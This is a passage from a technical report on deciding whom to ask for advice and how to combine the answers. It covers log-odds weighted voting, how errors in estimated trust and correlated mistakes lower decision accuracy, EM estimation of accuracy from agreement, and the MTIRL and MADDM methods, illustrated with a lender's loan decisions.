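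In a second task, where a rover looks for valuable rocks and each request for advice loses it one point, neither learning agent ever asked for advice. Asmar and Kochenderfer describe this as rational because advice from a suggester of unknown quality wasn't worth the point. But with the best suggester, an agent that assumed the advice was good scored 11.8 per trial, compared with 10.2 without advice. The learning agents missed that gain in every trial because they never made a first request. An agent that weighs the penalty for asking against the benefit can therefore miss a good source permanently, as a greedy agent can.

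### When planning is worth its computation

Planning helps most when a single decision is valuable, the lender can ask several questions before making it, and the answers matter in combination. It also requires a small number of sources and a realistic model of how good and bad advisors answer. Even then, the lender can save effort by planning selectively. Laouar and colleagues' algorithm considers possible future observations only where they would improve the expected result by more than a set percentage, and they prove a limit on the resulting loss. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses limited lookahead to decide whether an assistant should ask its user a question, because exact planning is intractable and existing solvers can't handle open-ended language.

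Sometimes a simple schedule does as well as planning when to ask. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, trained agents to buy advice from a language model only when its predicted value exceeded its price by a safety margin. On one navigation task, these agents made about 80 requests, compared with about 3,400 for agents that asked constantly. They did slightly better than agents that never asked, which in turn did better than agents that asked constantly. But agents that made the same number of requests early in each episode did equally well, so the benefit came from asking rarely, not from calculating when to ask. On a second task the advice didn't help, but the agents still made about 60 requests.

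If answers cost nothing, the lender only has to decide whether to use them. In *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026), a language model makes this decision without looking ahead, by comparing its estimated accuracy with and without its advisors' answers. As the researchers replaced more of the advice with wrong answers on a set of harder tasks, one model went from using advice on 90% of questions to using it on 21%. Its accuracy fell from 76.1% to 68.6%, still above the 66.5% it achieved alone. When it always used the advice, without BaRe-Mem's memory, its accuracy fell to 50.6%. The method does not save on fees, though, because the estimate depends partly on the content of the advisors' answers, so the model has to obtain them first.

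For a long series of similar questions, with equal fees and answers that the lender can check, Thompson sampling is usually enough. If the prior is right, it makes at most twice as many mistakes on average as a perfect planner. The experiments with SALE, Teacy and colleagues' agent, and Asmar and Kochenderfer's agent didn't include Thompson sampling, so they don't show how much planning would improve on it in such a case. On the lender's last question, Thompson sampling may pick the newcomer, which lowers the expected number of right answers by 0.06. That hardly matters for one small loan among thousands, but Thompson sampling is a poor way to decide a loan that could ruin the lender.

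## Weighted voting with estimated trust: how estimation errors become decision errors

After buying several opinions on a loan, the lender must combine them into one decision. A majority vote gives a proven advisor and a doubtful one equal weight. Weighting each vote by the lender's trust in the advisor works better, but an error in estimating that trust can reverse the decision.

### The log-odds rule

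Suppose repayment and default are equally likely beforehand, and the advisors make their mistakes independently. A "yes" from an advisor with trustworthiness p then multiplies the odds of repayment by p/(1 − p), and a "no" divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns this into addition, so the lender can give each advisor the weight

w = ln[p / (1 − p)]

and choose the answer with more total weight behind it. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, showed that no other rule is right more often, provided the lender knows every p.

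An advisor who flips a coin has a weight of 0. The weight is 0.41 at 60% accuracy, 1.39 at 80% and 4.60 at 99%, so one advisor who is right 99% of the time outvotes three who are right 80% of the time. Below 50% the weight is negative, which reverses the advisor's vote. Bai and colleagues ignore such sources instead. A dishonest source that expected the reversal could push the decision the wrong way by telling the truth.

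The rule maximizes how often the lender is right, which is different from maximizing profit. For the loan that earns $90 or loses $1,000, lending makes money on average only if the weight for "yes" exceeds the weight for "no" by more than ln(1,000/90), or 2.41. Two advisors at 80% who both say yes are enough, with a combined weight of 2.77, but one alone has a weight of only 1.39.

*Sharp bounds on aggregate expert error* (Kontorovich and Avital, 2024) uses the general form of the rule, which gives each source two rates. Let ψ be the share of good borrowers an advisor approves and η the share of bad borrowers it rejects. A "yes" then has weight ln[ψ/(1 − η)], a "no" has weight ln[η/(1 − ψ)], and the lender adds the logarithm of the prior odds of repayment to the "yes" side. The simple rule would give a weight of 1.39 to the advisor who says yes to everyone in a town where 80% of borrowers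 repay. The general rule gives that advisor's "yes" the correct weight, ln 1 = 0, because ψ = 1 and η = 0. To use it, the lender needs two Beta records per advisor, one for borrowers who repay and one for those who default.

### Four sources and a staircase

Bai and colleagues study four sources with trustworthiness 0.8, 0.75, 0.7 and 0.6, which give weights of 1.39, 1.10, 0.85 and 0.41. The fourth source's vote never changes the result. The closest case is when it sides with the first source against the other two, and their combined weight is then 1.79 against 1.95. The best rule is therefore a majority vote among the first three, which is right 84.5% of the time. A plain majority of all four, with a coin toss for ties, is right 80.2% of the time.

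Now suppose the lender knows the first three accuracies exactly but overrates the fourth source.

| Trust in the fourth source | What its vote can newly do | Accuracy of the decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| up to 0.64 | nothing | 84.5% |
| 0.64 to 0.76 | with the first, outvote the second and third | 83.9% |
| 0.76 to 0.84 | with the second, outvote the first and third | 81.0% |
| 0.84 to 0.97 | with the third, outvote the first and second | 75.9% |
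| above 0.97 | outvote all three others | 60.0% |

Accuracy falls in steps because four sources can divide in only eight ways, counting unanimity. The weights only determine which side wins each division, so a change in trust has no effect until it changes a winner. Bai and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of sources and that accuracy is highest on the plateau that contains the true values.

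The early steps are small because they reverse the outcome of splits in which the evidence was nearly balanced. The first and fourth sources are both right, and the second and third both wrong, on 3.6% of questions. The reverse happens on 4.2%, so siding with the first and fourth lowers accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. At the last step, the fourth source overrules the other three, although they are all right and it is wrong on 16.8% of questions, and it alone is right on only 0.9%.

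A small estimation error can move the lender off the best plateau. The first source's true accuracy is 0.8 and the plateau's upper edge is at 0.82, so a lender who trusts that source at 0.83 loses the 0.6 points. Underestimating the source changes nothing until trust falls to 0.66.

Bai and colleagues conclude from their calculations that overrating usually does more harm than underrating. Their explanation is that an overrated source sways many decisions, while an underrated one matters only when the vote is close. The extremes show how far this goes:

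| Source's trustworthiness | Accuracy if the lender ignores it | Accuracy if it overrules everyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| 0.75 | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| 0.7 | 81.0% | 70.0% |
| 0.6 | 84.5% | 60.0% |

For three of the four sources, ignoring the source's information loses less than letting it overrule everyone, which discards the information from all the others. Ignoring the lender's best source loses more than letting it overrule the rest, so the advice to err on the low side suits doubtful sources better than the best one.

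### What unbiased trust guarantees

In practice, the lender's trust will be too high for some advisors and too low for others. Bai and colleagues call trust unbiased if each trust value equals the average true accuracy of the advisors who have it, so that advisors with a trust of 0.7 are right 70% of the time on average. They prove two theorems for unbiased trust.

First, the lender's expected accuracy equals the accuracy it calculates by treating its trust values as true. Fixed trust values determine which side wins for every way the sources can split. The chance of a right decision is then a sum of products that is linear in each source's accuracy, so errors above and below the trust value cancel on average, provided the sources' accuracies are independent of each other.

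Suppose three advisors each have a trust of 0.7, and each one's true accuracy is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. If their true accuracies are independent, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time on average over the eight possible combinations, exactly as it would be if every advisor's accuracy were 0.7. But if the three trained at the same firm, so that all of them are at 0.9 or all are at 0.5, the vote is right 97.2% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, for an average of 73.6%. Each trust value is still unbiased, but the lender is overconfident because he expects the vote to be right 78.4% of the time.

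The second theorem limits how much the lender loses by not knowing the true accuracies. Let A be the accuracy the lender believes it has and tᵢ its trust in source i, and suppose that source's true accuracy is certain to lie within δᵢ of tᵢ. Then

loss ≤ (1 − A) · [1 − the product over all sources of (1 − δᵢ / (2(1 − tᵢ)))].

A simpler but weaker limit is (1 − A)/2 times the sum of all the δᵢ/(1 − tᵢ).

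If the four sources' values are used as trust and every true accuracy is within 0.05 of its value, A is 0.845 and the bracketed term is 0.32. The loss is then at most 5.0 percentage points, or 5.7 by the simpler formula. The real loss is much smaller, averaging 0.6 points even when it is largest, which is when every accuracy is at one end or the other of its range. In the example with three independent advisors, a lender who knew which ones were at 0.9 would be right 85.9% of the time, so the loss is 7.5 points, compared with a limit of 15.2.

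Bai and colleagues also varied the number of sources from 1 to 11, all with a trust of 0.7, and the loss hardly changed. More sources mean more weights to get wrong, but they also make close votes less common.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to Beta records, because a Beta distribution allows every accuracy from 0 to 1 and so no useful δ is certain to hold. A lender could set δ to two standard deviations, which is 0.08 for the advisor with Beta(81, 21), but the result would be only a rough guide.

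### Trust learned from a limited number of answers

Neither theorem says how many checked answers the lender needs before its trust values are good enough. Berend and Kontorovich (2015), in *A Finite Sample Analysis of the Naive Bayes Classifier*, start with known accuracies and add up a quantity they call the committee potential:

Φ = sum over all sources of (p − ½) · ln[p / (1 − p)].

The optimal rule's probability of error is at most e^(−Φ/2) and at least 3/[4(1 + e^(2Φ + 4√Φ))], so it falls roughly exponentially toward zero as Φ grows. A source with accuracy 0.8 adds 0.42 to Φ, about as much as ten sources with accuracy 0.6, which add 0.04 each.

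For a small panel, the limits are too wide to be useful. The four sources have a Φ of 0.90, which puts the error between 0.3% and 64%. The actual error is 15.5%. The newer limits from Kontorovich and Avital narrow the range to between 11% and 31%.

When the lender has to estimate the accuracies, Berend and Kontorovich distinguish two situations. In the low-confidence regime each source may have answered as few as one test question. The logarithm is dangerous here, because a source with a perfect record would get an infinite weight. They use the success rate minus ½ as the weight instead, and prove that the probability of error is at most

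exp[−(8/n) · (sum of (p − ½)²)²]

for n sources. If every source is right 70% of the time, this guarantees an error below 1% with 360 sources. With known accuracies, 55 are enough for the same guarantee.

The cautious weights also underuse an excellent advisor, since no weight can exceed ½. Suppose one advisor is always right and two others are each right slightly more than 75% of the time. The two can outvote the perfect advisor, so the group is wrong whenever both of them are, on about 1 question in 16. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that, when the accuracies are known, such weights never raise the error rate more than 1/16 above that of the optimal rule.

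In the high-confidence regime, the lender has enough answers to put the success rates directly into the log-odds formula. To guarantee with 95% probability that every weight is within 0.1 of its true value, the theorem requires about 41,000 checked answers from the best of the four sources. The required number depends on the sources' true accuracies, so the lender can't tell when it has met the condition. A second version of the theorem uses only observed success rates and shows when the lender should refrain from a high-confidence decision, but its error allowance must be at least the sum of 1/√m over the sources, where m is the number of answers from each. With four sources and 100 answers each, that minimum is 40%.

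A prior avoids much of this. If the accuracies come from known Beta distributions, Berend and Kontorovich prove that the best weight is

w = ln(α / β),

where α and β are the current parameters of the source's Beta record. This is the log-odds formula with the posterior mean in place of p. An advisor with Beta(81, 21) gets a weight of 1.35, one with Beta(9, 3) gets 1.10, and a newcomer with Beta(1, 1) gets nothing. A lender who picks its advisors by Thompson sampling should therefore still weight their votes by the means and not by the random draws.

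The difference matters most for short records. Suppose the lender knows the exact accuracy of the first three sources and has checked three answers from the fourth. The fourth source is right 60% of the time, so there is a 21.6% chance that all three answers are right. If they are, a lender who uses the raw success rate lets the fourth source decide everything and is right only 60% of the time. With a uniform prior, the lender's trust in that source is 0.8 and 81.0% of decisions are right. Averaged over all possible results of the three checks, 78.9% of decisions are right with the raw rate and 83.7% with the Beta record.

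Berend and Kontorovich compared the methods in simulations with five sources and 100,000 trials. When accuracies came from a uniform distribution, the raw log-odds weights needed about 60 answers per source to overtake the cautious weights, and the Beta weights beat both at every sample size. In another simulation, with one nearly perfect source, two fairly good ones and two close to guessing, the raw log-odds weights were the best of the three from about 13 answers onwards. They still gave unlimited weight to any source with a perfect record, but that was usually the nearly perfect source.

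They could not find a useful formula for the error of the Beta rule before the test answers are in. Once the lender has the records, though, it can use Bai and colleagues' first theorem. If the prior is right, the posterior means are unbiased in the theorem's sense, so the lender can compute its expected accuracy by treating those means as the true values.

### When selective asking breaks the guarantee

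Statisticians usually call an estimate unbiased if it equals the true value on average over repeated samples. A raw success rate from a fixed number of tests meets that condition, but not the one in the theorem. For example, advisors with three right answers out of three have a success rate of 1, but their average accuracy is 0.8 if accuracies are uniformly distributed. Selective asking also pulls raw success rates down on average and violates Berend and Kontorovich's assumption that the lender fixes the number of tests in advance.

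With the right prior, posterior means stay unbiased under selective asking too. A wrong prior causes larger errors under selective asking, because the sources the lender passes over keep short records. Suppose all newcomers are guessing, and the lender starts each from Beta(1, 1). Those who get their first question right have a trust of 0.67. If the lender lets three of them vote on a loan, it will expect their majority to be right 74% of the time, but the true rate is 50%. Bai and colleagues leave biased trust to future work.

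### Correlated errors

Weighted voting can fail even when each source's accuracy is known exactly, if the sources make the same mistakes. Suppose advisor A is right 80% of the time, and B and C are each right 70% of the time but always give the same answer because they use the same credit report. B and C have a combined weight of 1.69 against A's 1.39, so they win whenever they disagree with A. The lender, treating all three as independent, expects to be right 82.6% of the time. But it always follows B and C, so it is right 70% of the time and would do better to ask A alone.

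Partly correlated errors among advisors can also make a profitable loan policy lose money. Suppose three advisors are each right 80% of the time. On half of all applications they rely on a shared source and give the same answer, and on the rest they judge independently. The correlation between any two advisors' errors is then 0.5.

| | Independent advisors | Correlation of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
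| Accuracy of a majority vote | 89.6% | 84.8% |
| Chance of repayment after three "yes" answers | 98.5% | 86.3% |
| Average result of the $1,000 loan after three "yes" answers | gain of $73 | loss of $59 |

The majority vote loses less than five points of accuracy, but the lender is far too confident in a unanimous answer. Three "yes" answers seem to clear the 92% required for the loan but actually fall short of it.

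*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of right answers among N sources with the same accuracy p and an average correlation ρ:

p(1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.

The average of N independent sources would have a variance of p(1 − p)/N, so the average of N correlated sources has the same variance as that of N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent ones. The three advisors count as 1.5 independent advisors, and a hundred would count as just under 2. This effective number stays below 1/ρ however many advisors the lender adds. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives such a ceiling for AI models that judge other models' answers, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the effective size of one panel of nine at about 2.2.

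The effective number describes the variance but doesn't by itself give the error of the vote. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates that error for a model where a shared factor makes some questions harder for every source. If each source is right 80% of the time and the shared factor accounts for half the variation in their hidden scores, a majority vote is wrong on 11.7% of questions even with an unlimited number of sources. Without the shared factor, the error would fall to zero as more sources were added.

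Better weights can help when some advisors are more correlated than others. For example, the lender could count B and C as one advisor. If all the advisors are equally accurate and equally correlated, reweighting doesn't help, and the lender can only lower its confidence or look for an advisor who works differently. Nitzan and Paroush later considered interdependent voters in *The significance of independent decisions*, which explicitly identifies the best rule for the special case of total interdependence.

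Separate Beta records for B and C show how often each advisor was wrong, but not whether they were wrong about the same borrowers. To find that out, the lender also has to count joint mistakes for each pair of advisors, and twenty advisors form 190 pairs. If the lender rarely asks two advisors about the same borrower, it will have little evidence about whether their errors coincide.

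## MTIRL: learning trust in trainers without correct answers

Every weighted vote needs trust values, and so far the lender has obtained them by checking answers. When nobody reveals the correct answers, the lender can observe only which sources agree with each other. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed that this agreement can be enough to estimate trust values. In the medical problem they studied, the people who compile a patient's record make mistakes, and the patient's true response is not available to check them against.

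### Accuracy from agreement

Suppose two sources have accuracies p and q, make independent errors, and choose between two possible answers. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = ½ + ½ · (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

Among sources that are better than chance, the more accurate ones agree with the others more often. The agreement rate between two sources doesn't determine how accurate each one is, since 74% agreement could come from accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 or from two of about 0.85. With three sources, there are three pairwise agreement rates, which are enough to work out the three unknown accuracies.

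Suppose advisors A and B agree on 74% of applications, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If a is A's accuracy, then (2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So 2a − 1 = 0.8, and A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

With more sources and limited data, the rates won't fit together exactly. Dawid and Skene therefore look for the accuracies that make the observed answers most probable. They use the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps:

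1. Use the current accuracies to calculate how probable each answer to each question is.
2. Re-estimate each source's accuracy as the average probability that its answers were right.

In the example, the lender could start by scoring each source against the majority vote. With plenty of data, this gives accuracies of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.77. B and C look better than they are because each source's own vote helps decide the majority. The next round gives 0.88, 0.82 and 0.72, and later rounds slowly approach the true values. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure".

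In *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, Gao and Zhou (2013) studied how well a modified version of this works when each source has a single accuracy. With enough sources and questions, the estimated accuracies are about as precise as they would be if every correct answer were known. The method can also find the right answers when most of the crowd are guessing, whereas majority voting can then keep making errors however many people vote. But the method depends on the model being right, and majority voting is more robust when the model is wrong. An estimated accuracy of exactly 0 or 1 never changes again, so Gao and Zhou keep the estimates away from both values. A Beta prior can also do this.

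People seem to infer accuracy from agreement too, though not very reliably. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, ran nine experiments in which 360 people got to know two computerized advisors and then chose which to consult. In one task, people judged which of two boxes held more dots, and were right 71% of the time on their own. By the formula above, an advisor with 80% accuracy should agree with them on 63% of trials, and one with 60% accuracy on 54%. People chose the more accurate advisor 57% of the time without learning the correct answers. In a harder task about historical dates, they showed no clear preference for the more accurate advisor without feedback, but chose it 67% of the time with feedback. When one advisor was accurate and the other mostly agreed with them, people split about evenly without feedback and chose the accurate one 83%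 of the time with feedback.

### A second solution that fits equally well

The calculation for A took the positive square root of 0.64. The negative root, −0.8, is just as valid. It makes A right 10% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, and it reverses the inferred answer to every question. To see why the data can't rule this out, write down the probability of the answers to one question when both answers are equally likely beforehand:

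½ · (product over sources of the chance of what each said, if the truth is "yes") + ½ · (the same product, if the truth is "no").

If every accuracy p becomes 1 − p, the two products swap places and the sum stays the same. So three experts who are nearly always right and three saboteurs who are nearly always wrong produce identical data, however many questions the lender asks. EM will converge to whichever solution is closer to its starting point.

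Choosing between the two solutions requires knowledge or an assumption from outside the answers. If the lender knows that 80% of borrowers repay, it can reject the solution in which 80% default. Otherwise it has to assume that its sources are mostly better than chance. Gao and Zhou pick the solution in which the average accuracy is above ½. Another version of this assumption is that more than half of the sources are better than chance. The two versions usually agree, but not always. If the true accuracies are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, most of the sources are better than chance but the average is 0.43, so Gao and Zhou's rule would choose the reversed solution.

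### Trust and two kinds of vote

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by rewarding it for its actions. In many tasks the reward comes only at the end, which makes learning slow, so people can help by judging individual actions along the way. *MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) describes a system that uses several imperfect trainers at once. Each trainer says whether the agent's action was the best one available, and the system combines these judgments into a positive or negative reward. It gets no feedback on whether that reward was correct. The paper assumes that more than half of the trainers do better than chance.

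They describe MTIRL as the first system of its kind to combine advice from several trainers. However, *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) had already proposed a method that estimates each trainer's reliability as feedback comes in and uses those estimates to combine the feedback.

MTIRL represents trust with subjective logic, a framework that separates what the evidence supports from how much evidence there is. If a trainer has been credited with r right and w wrong judgments, then

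belief = r / (r + w + 2), disbelief = w / (r + w + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + w + 2).

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1. Trust is belief plus half the uncertainty, or (r + 1)/(r + w + 2). This is the mean of a Beta record that started from Beta(1, 1). A new trainer has an uncertainty of 1 and a trust of 0.5. After 8 right and 2 wrong judgments, belief is 0.67, disbelief and uncertainty are both 0.17, and trust is 0.75.

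The system then calculates the probability that the action was good in two ways. The Bayesian vote multiplies probabilities, as in the log-odds rule. Before scaling, the support for "good" is

(product of trust over trainers who said "good") × (product of 1 − trust over those who said "bad"),

and the support for "bad" is the same with the two groups exchanged. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities.

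The MTIRL and MADDM papers both print this as a double product over pairs of trainers, one from each side. Taken literally, the double product counts each trainer once for every trainer on the other side. Any split among equally trusted trainers would then be a tie, and even a unanimous vote would give 50%, because there would be no pairs to multiply. This report uses the standard formula, which appears in Guo's doctoral thesis, *Multi-Advisor Sequential Decision-Making Without Ground Truth* (Guo, 2023).

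The second method is a trust-weighted vote. The probability of "good" is the total trust in the trainers who said "good" divided by the total trust in all the trainers who answered. This rule is crude because it gives half a vote to a trainer who is known to be guessing, and it treats any unanimous answer as certain.

Guo tested the two methods with simulated advisors whose trust values started out random and moved step by step towards their true accuracies. The weighted vote was generally better while the trust values were poor, and the Bayesian vote was better once they were good. MTIRL therefore mixes them:

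probability = (1 − U) × Bayesian vote + U × weighted vote,

where U is the average uncertainty of the trainers who answered.

Suppose one trainer with a trust of 0.7 says "good" and two with a trust of 0.55 say "bad". The Bayesian vote gives "good" a probability of 61%, but the weighted vote gives it 39%. If these trust values are based on almost no evidence and U is 0.8, the mixture is 43% and the system follows the majority. With long records and a U of 0.1, the mixture is 59%, so the system follows the single, more trusted trainer.

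The weighted vote also gets the learning started. While every trust value is 0.5, the Bayesian vote gives 50% whatever the trainers say, because the two mirror-image solutions are equally likely. The weighted vote breaks the tie in favor of the majority, which relies on the assumption that most trainers are better than chance.

### Fractional credit

After each vote, the system updates the trainers' records as if the winning answer were correct. A full point would be too much when the vote was close, so the amount of credit is the gap between the two probabilities:

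credit = |probability of "good" − probability of "bad"|.

Trainers on the winning side add this amount to their right answers, and those on the losing side add it to their wrong answers.

When three new sources split two to one, each starts with α = β = 1, in the notation of Guo and colleagues' MADDM paper, and so has a trust of 0.5. The Bayesian vote gives the majority's answer 50%, and the weighted vote gives it 1.0/1.5, or 67%. The average uncertainty is 1, so the mixture equals the weighted vote, and the credit is 0.67 − 0.33 = 1/3. Adding the credit raises α to 4/3 for the two sources in the majority and β to 4/3 for the third. The trust of each majority source rises to (4/3)/(7/3), or 0.57, and the third's falls to 0.43.

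If the same three sources keep splitting in the same way, the system quickly becomes surer:

| Question | Probability of the majority's answer | Credit | Majority's trust afterwards | Third source's trust afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 72% | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 87% | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 92% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

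This is reasonable if the third source is poor. But the numbers would be the same if the third source were an expert and the other two shared a mistaken belief. Once trust in the third source is below 0.5, the Bayesian vote even counts its answers as evidence for the opposite.

Fractional credit slows this down at the beginning, when a mistake would do the most damage to later decisions, but it does not make the trust values accurate. If a source's answer has a 67% chance of being right, the EM algorithm gives the source 0.67 of a right answer and 0.33 of a wrong one. MTIRL gives it 0.33 of a right answer and no part of a wrong one. Right answers minus wrong answers come to 0.33 under both methods, but MTIRL does not record the chance that the answer was wrong. If a trainer is always on the winning side and each winning answer has an 80% chance of being right, EM would move that trainer's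 trust towards 0.8, while MTIRL moves it towards 1.

A trainer who answers alone gains trust without confirmation, because the weighted vote is then 100% for that trainer's answer. Starting from 0.5, the trainer's trust rises to 0.67, 0.74 and 0.78 over three answers, whatever the answers are.

### Fifty trainers and a thousand questions

Guo and colleagues first tested the vote on its own. A simulated agent faced 1,000 questions in a row, each with two possible answers. Each of 50 trainers had a 10% chance of responding to any question, so about five responded to each one, and only about 3% of questions had a single respondent. The researchers varied the trainers' average accuracy from 0.51 to 1 (50 values) and the standard deviation of their accuracies from 0 to 0.5 (six values), and ran each of the 300 combinations 100 times.

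They compared the mixture with the Bayesian vote, the weighted vote and a plain majority vote. The mixture was the most accurate in nearly all settings, and its differences from the other methods were statistically significant in 487 of 900 comparisons. When all the trainers were equally accurate and below 75%, the plain and weighted votes did slightly better than the mixture. This makes sense, because any difference in trust between equally accurate trainers was an error.

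Guo later repeated the experiment with 1,000 runs per setting and varied how the system gave credit. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions, averaged over all 50 levels of trainer accuracy. The first three columns of results use an ordinary Beta record.

| Spread of accuracies | Weighted vote | Bayesian vote | Mixture | Mixture with fractional credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
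| 0 | 82.8 | 74.2 | 80.2 | 81.7 |
| 0.1 | 83.6 | 75.7 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| 0.3 | 84.3 | 80.5 | 88.6 | 89.6 |
| 0.5 | 83.4 | 80.3 | 88.8 | 89.7 |

Most of the benefit comes from the mixture. Fractional credit adds only about one percentage point, or one and a half when the trainers are alike. The Bayesian vote, which would be the best rule if the trust values were right, comes last in every row. Part of the reason may be that all the trust values start out equal, so Guo's procedure breaks the initial tie at random, and whichever trainers happen to match that random choice gain trust.

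The full method differed significantly from the other methods in 1,084 of 1,500 comparisons. It helped most when trainers' accuracy varied widely and was mediocre on average. With a spread of 0.3 and an average accuracy between 0.55 and 0.75, it was about 10% more accurate than the Bayesian and weighted votes. When trainers were very good, all the methods worked about equally well.

### Asking again about doubtful answers

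An agent in training meets the same situation many times, and asking the trainers about every action would wear them out. MTIRL stores their judgments for each combination of situation and action. When the combination comes up again, the system recalculates the vote from the stored judgments with its current trust values. If the gap between the two probabilities is now c, it asks the trainers again with probability

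1 − c.

If it doesn't ask, it uses the recalculated answer. If it does, it adds the new judgments to the old ones and votes again. The thesis version also removes the credit from the earlier vote, so the same judgments don't count twice in the trainers' records.

After the first split in the example, the trust values are 0.57, 0.57 and 0.43. The recalculated gap is 0.45, so the system would ask again 55% of the time. After five such splits it would ask again only 11% of the time. The rule directs questions to cases where the system is uncertain, so it will rarely revisit a confident error. It also ignores how much the answer matters and what it takes to get it.

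Guo and colleagues tested this rule with an agent that had to cross a 10-by-10 grid to a goal without stepping on a cliff square. The agent learned only from the judgments of five simulated trainers, whose accuracies had a spread of 0.2 and an average between 0.51 and 1. It had up to 500 attempts of at most 200 moves each. One version of the system asked the trainers about each combination only once and kept the result, while another asked them after every move.

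When the trainers' average accuracy was between 0.55 and 0.9, MTIRL, which re-asked selectively, came closer to the best route than the other two agents. Outside that range, the three were similar. The differences were significant in 38 of 100 comparisons, so the evidence for selective re-asking is weaker than the evidence for the vote. The agents differed more clearly in how much feedback they used. Asking after every move took around ten times as much and did no better. Asking only once took slightly less feedback than MTIRL, but one wrong reward could leave the agent going round in circles, and with average accuracy below 0.8 it used almost twice as many steps in training.

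The researchers explain that unlimited feedback failed because indiscriminate asking can replace a correct judgment with a wrong one, so the accuracy of the rewards never improves. Five trainers who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 84% of the time, and a new vote that replaces the old one is no more accurate. Pooling two rounds of answers raises this to 90% if ties are settled by a coin toss. The experiment therefore shows only that extra feedback is wasted if the system doesn't combine it with the earlier answers. A version that asked every time and pooled all the answers might have found the best route more often, but it would have needed just as much feedback.

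Even the 90% figure depends on trainers making independent random errors each time, as the simulated ones did. Real trainers, like real advisors, would probably repeat their errors, so asking different trainers would help more than asking the same one again.

A newer method uses the environment as a partial check on the trainers. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) credit each trainer with the expected numbers of right and wrong answers, as EM does, and repeat the calculation until it settles. Every trainer starts from Beta(90, 10), which assumes that trainers are good. This prior changes slowly. If the system could check the answers of a trainer who is right 30% of the time, trust would still be 0.6 after 100 of them. But the agent also receives ordinary rewards from its task, which provide evidence about which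 actions are good without relying on the trainers. In a small Pac-Man game, agents that estimated reliability did well even when the true accuracy was only 0.2. Agents that wrongly assumed 0.8 did poorly, although assuming 0.8 gave the best results when it was true.

Erskine and colleagues also use uncertainty to choose what to ask about, but they measure uncertainty about whether an action is the best one, given both the feedback and the agent's own experience. On a simulator of type 1 diabetes, with five simulated trainers whose accuracies ranged from 0.3 to 0.9, the agent kept a virtual adult's blood sugar in the target range 89% of the time during training, compared with 80% when it asked about randomly chosen actions and 61% with no feedback. In a taxi game, where many routes lead to success, choosing questions by uncertainty made almost no difference.

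## MADDM: hiring advisors by Thompson sampling and revising their records

MTIRL learns how far to trust whichever trainers respond, and their answers are free. A lender who pays for each opinion must also decide whom to ask and when to stop. MADDM (the Multi-Advisor Dynamic Decision-Making Method) adds these two decisions to MTIRL's vote and fractional credit. Guo and colleagues designed it for a decision-maker who never sees a correct answer and at first knows only the advisors' prices.

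### The problem

Yes-or-no decisions arrive one at a time. Each brings a known gain G if the final answer is right and a known loss L if it is wrong. The aim is to maximize the total gains over all decisions, minus the losses and the fees of the advisors hired for each decision.

If the final answer is right with probability P, the expected result before fees is P · G − (1 − P) · L. Each additional percentage point of accuracy is therefore worth (G + L)/100, so how much advice is worth buying depends on the gain and loss only through their sum. A decision with a gain of $190 and a loss of $10 justifies the same fees as one with a gain and loss of $100 each.

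This formal problem doesn't quite fit the loan that motivates it. A lender who declines a loan neither earns the $90 nor loses the $1,000, but in MADDM every right answer earns G and every wrong one loses L. MADDM always chooses the more probable answer, so it would make the loan at an 80% chance of repayment, for an average loss of $128. The lender could keep MADDM's probabilities and apply the 92% threshold to them, but would then need a different estimate of the value of advice.

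### The hiring loop

For each decision, MADDM does the following:

1. Give "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each.
2. For every advisor not yet hired, draw a trust value t from that advisor's Beta record.
3. Work out how much the probability of "yes" would rise if the advisor said yes, and how much the probability of "no" would rise if the advisor said no. The expected contribution is (2t − 1) × the average of the two rises × (G + L).
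4. Subtract the price. If the highest result is positive, hire that advisor and get the answer.
5. Recalculate the probabilities, using the mean of each hired advisor's record and not the draw. Return to step 2 with fresh draws.
6. When no advisor's contribution exceeds the price, stop and take the more probable answer.

The Bayesian part of the vote alone gives a simple formula for the first hire. An answer from an advisor with a draw of t moves the probability from 0.5 to t, so for t above 0.5 the contribution is

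2 · (t − 0.5)² · (G + L).

Suppose an unknown advisor charges $16. If gain and loss are $100 each, the contribution is 400 · (t − 0.5)², which exceeds $16 when the draw t is above 0.70. Draws from Beta(1, 1) are uniform, so this happens 30% of the time. If gain and loss are $500 each, the draw only has to be above 0.59, which happens 41% of the time.

Here is a complete decision with $100 at stake either way and three advisors. Advisor A has the record Beta(81, 21), B has Beta(9, 3) and C is new.

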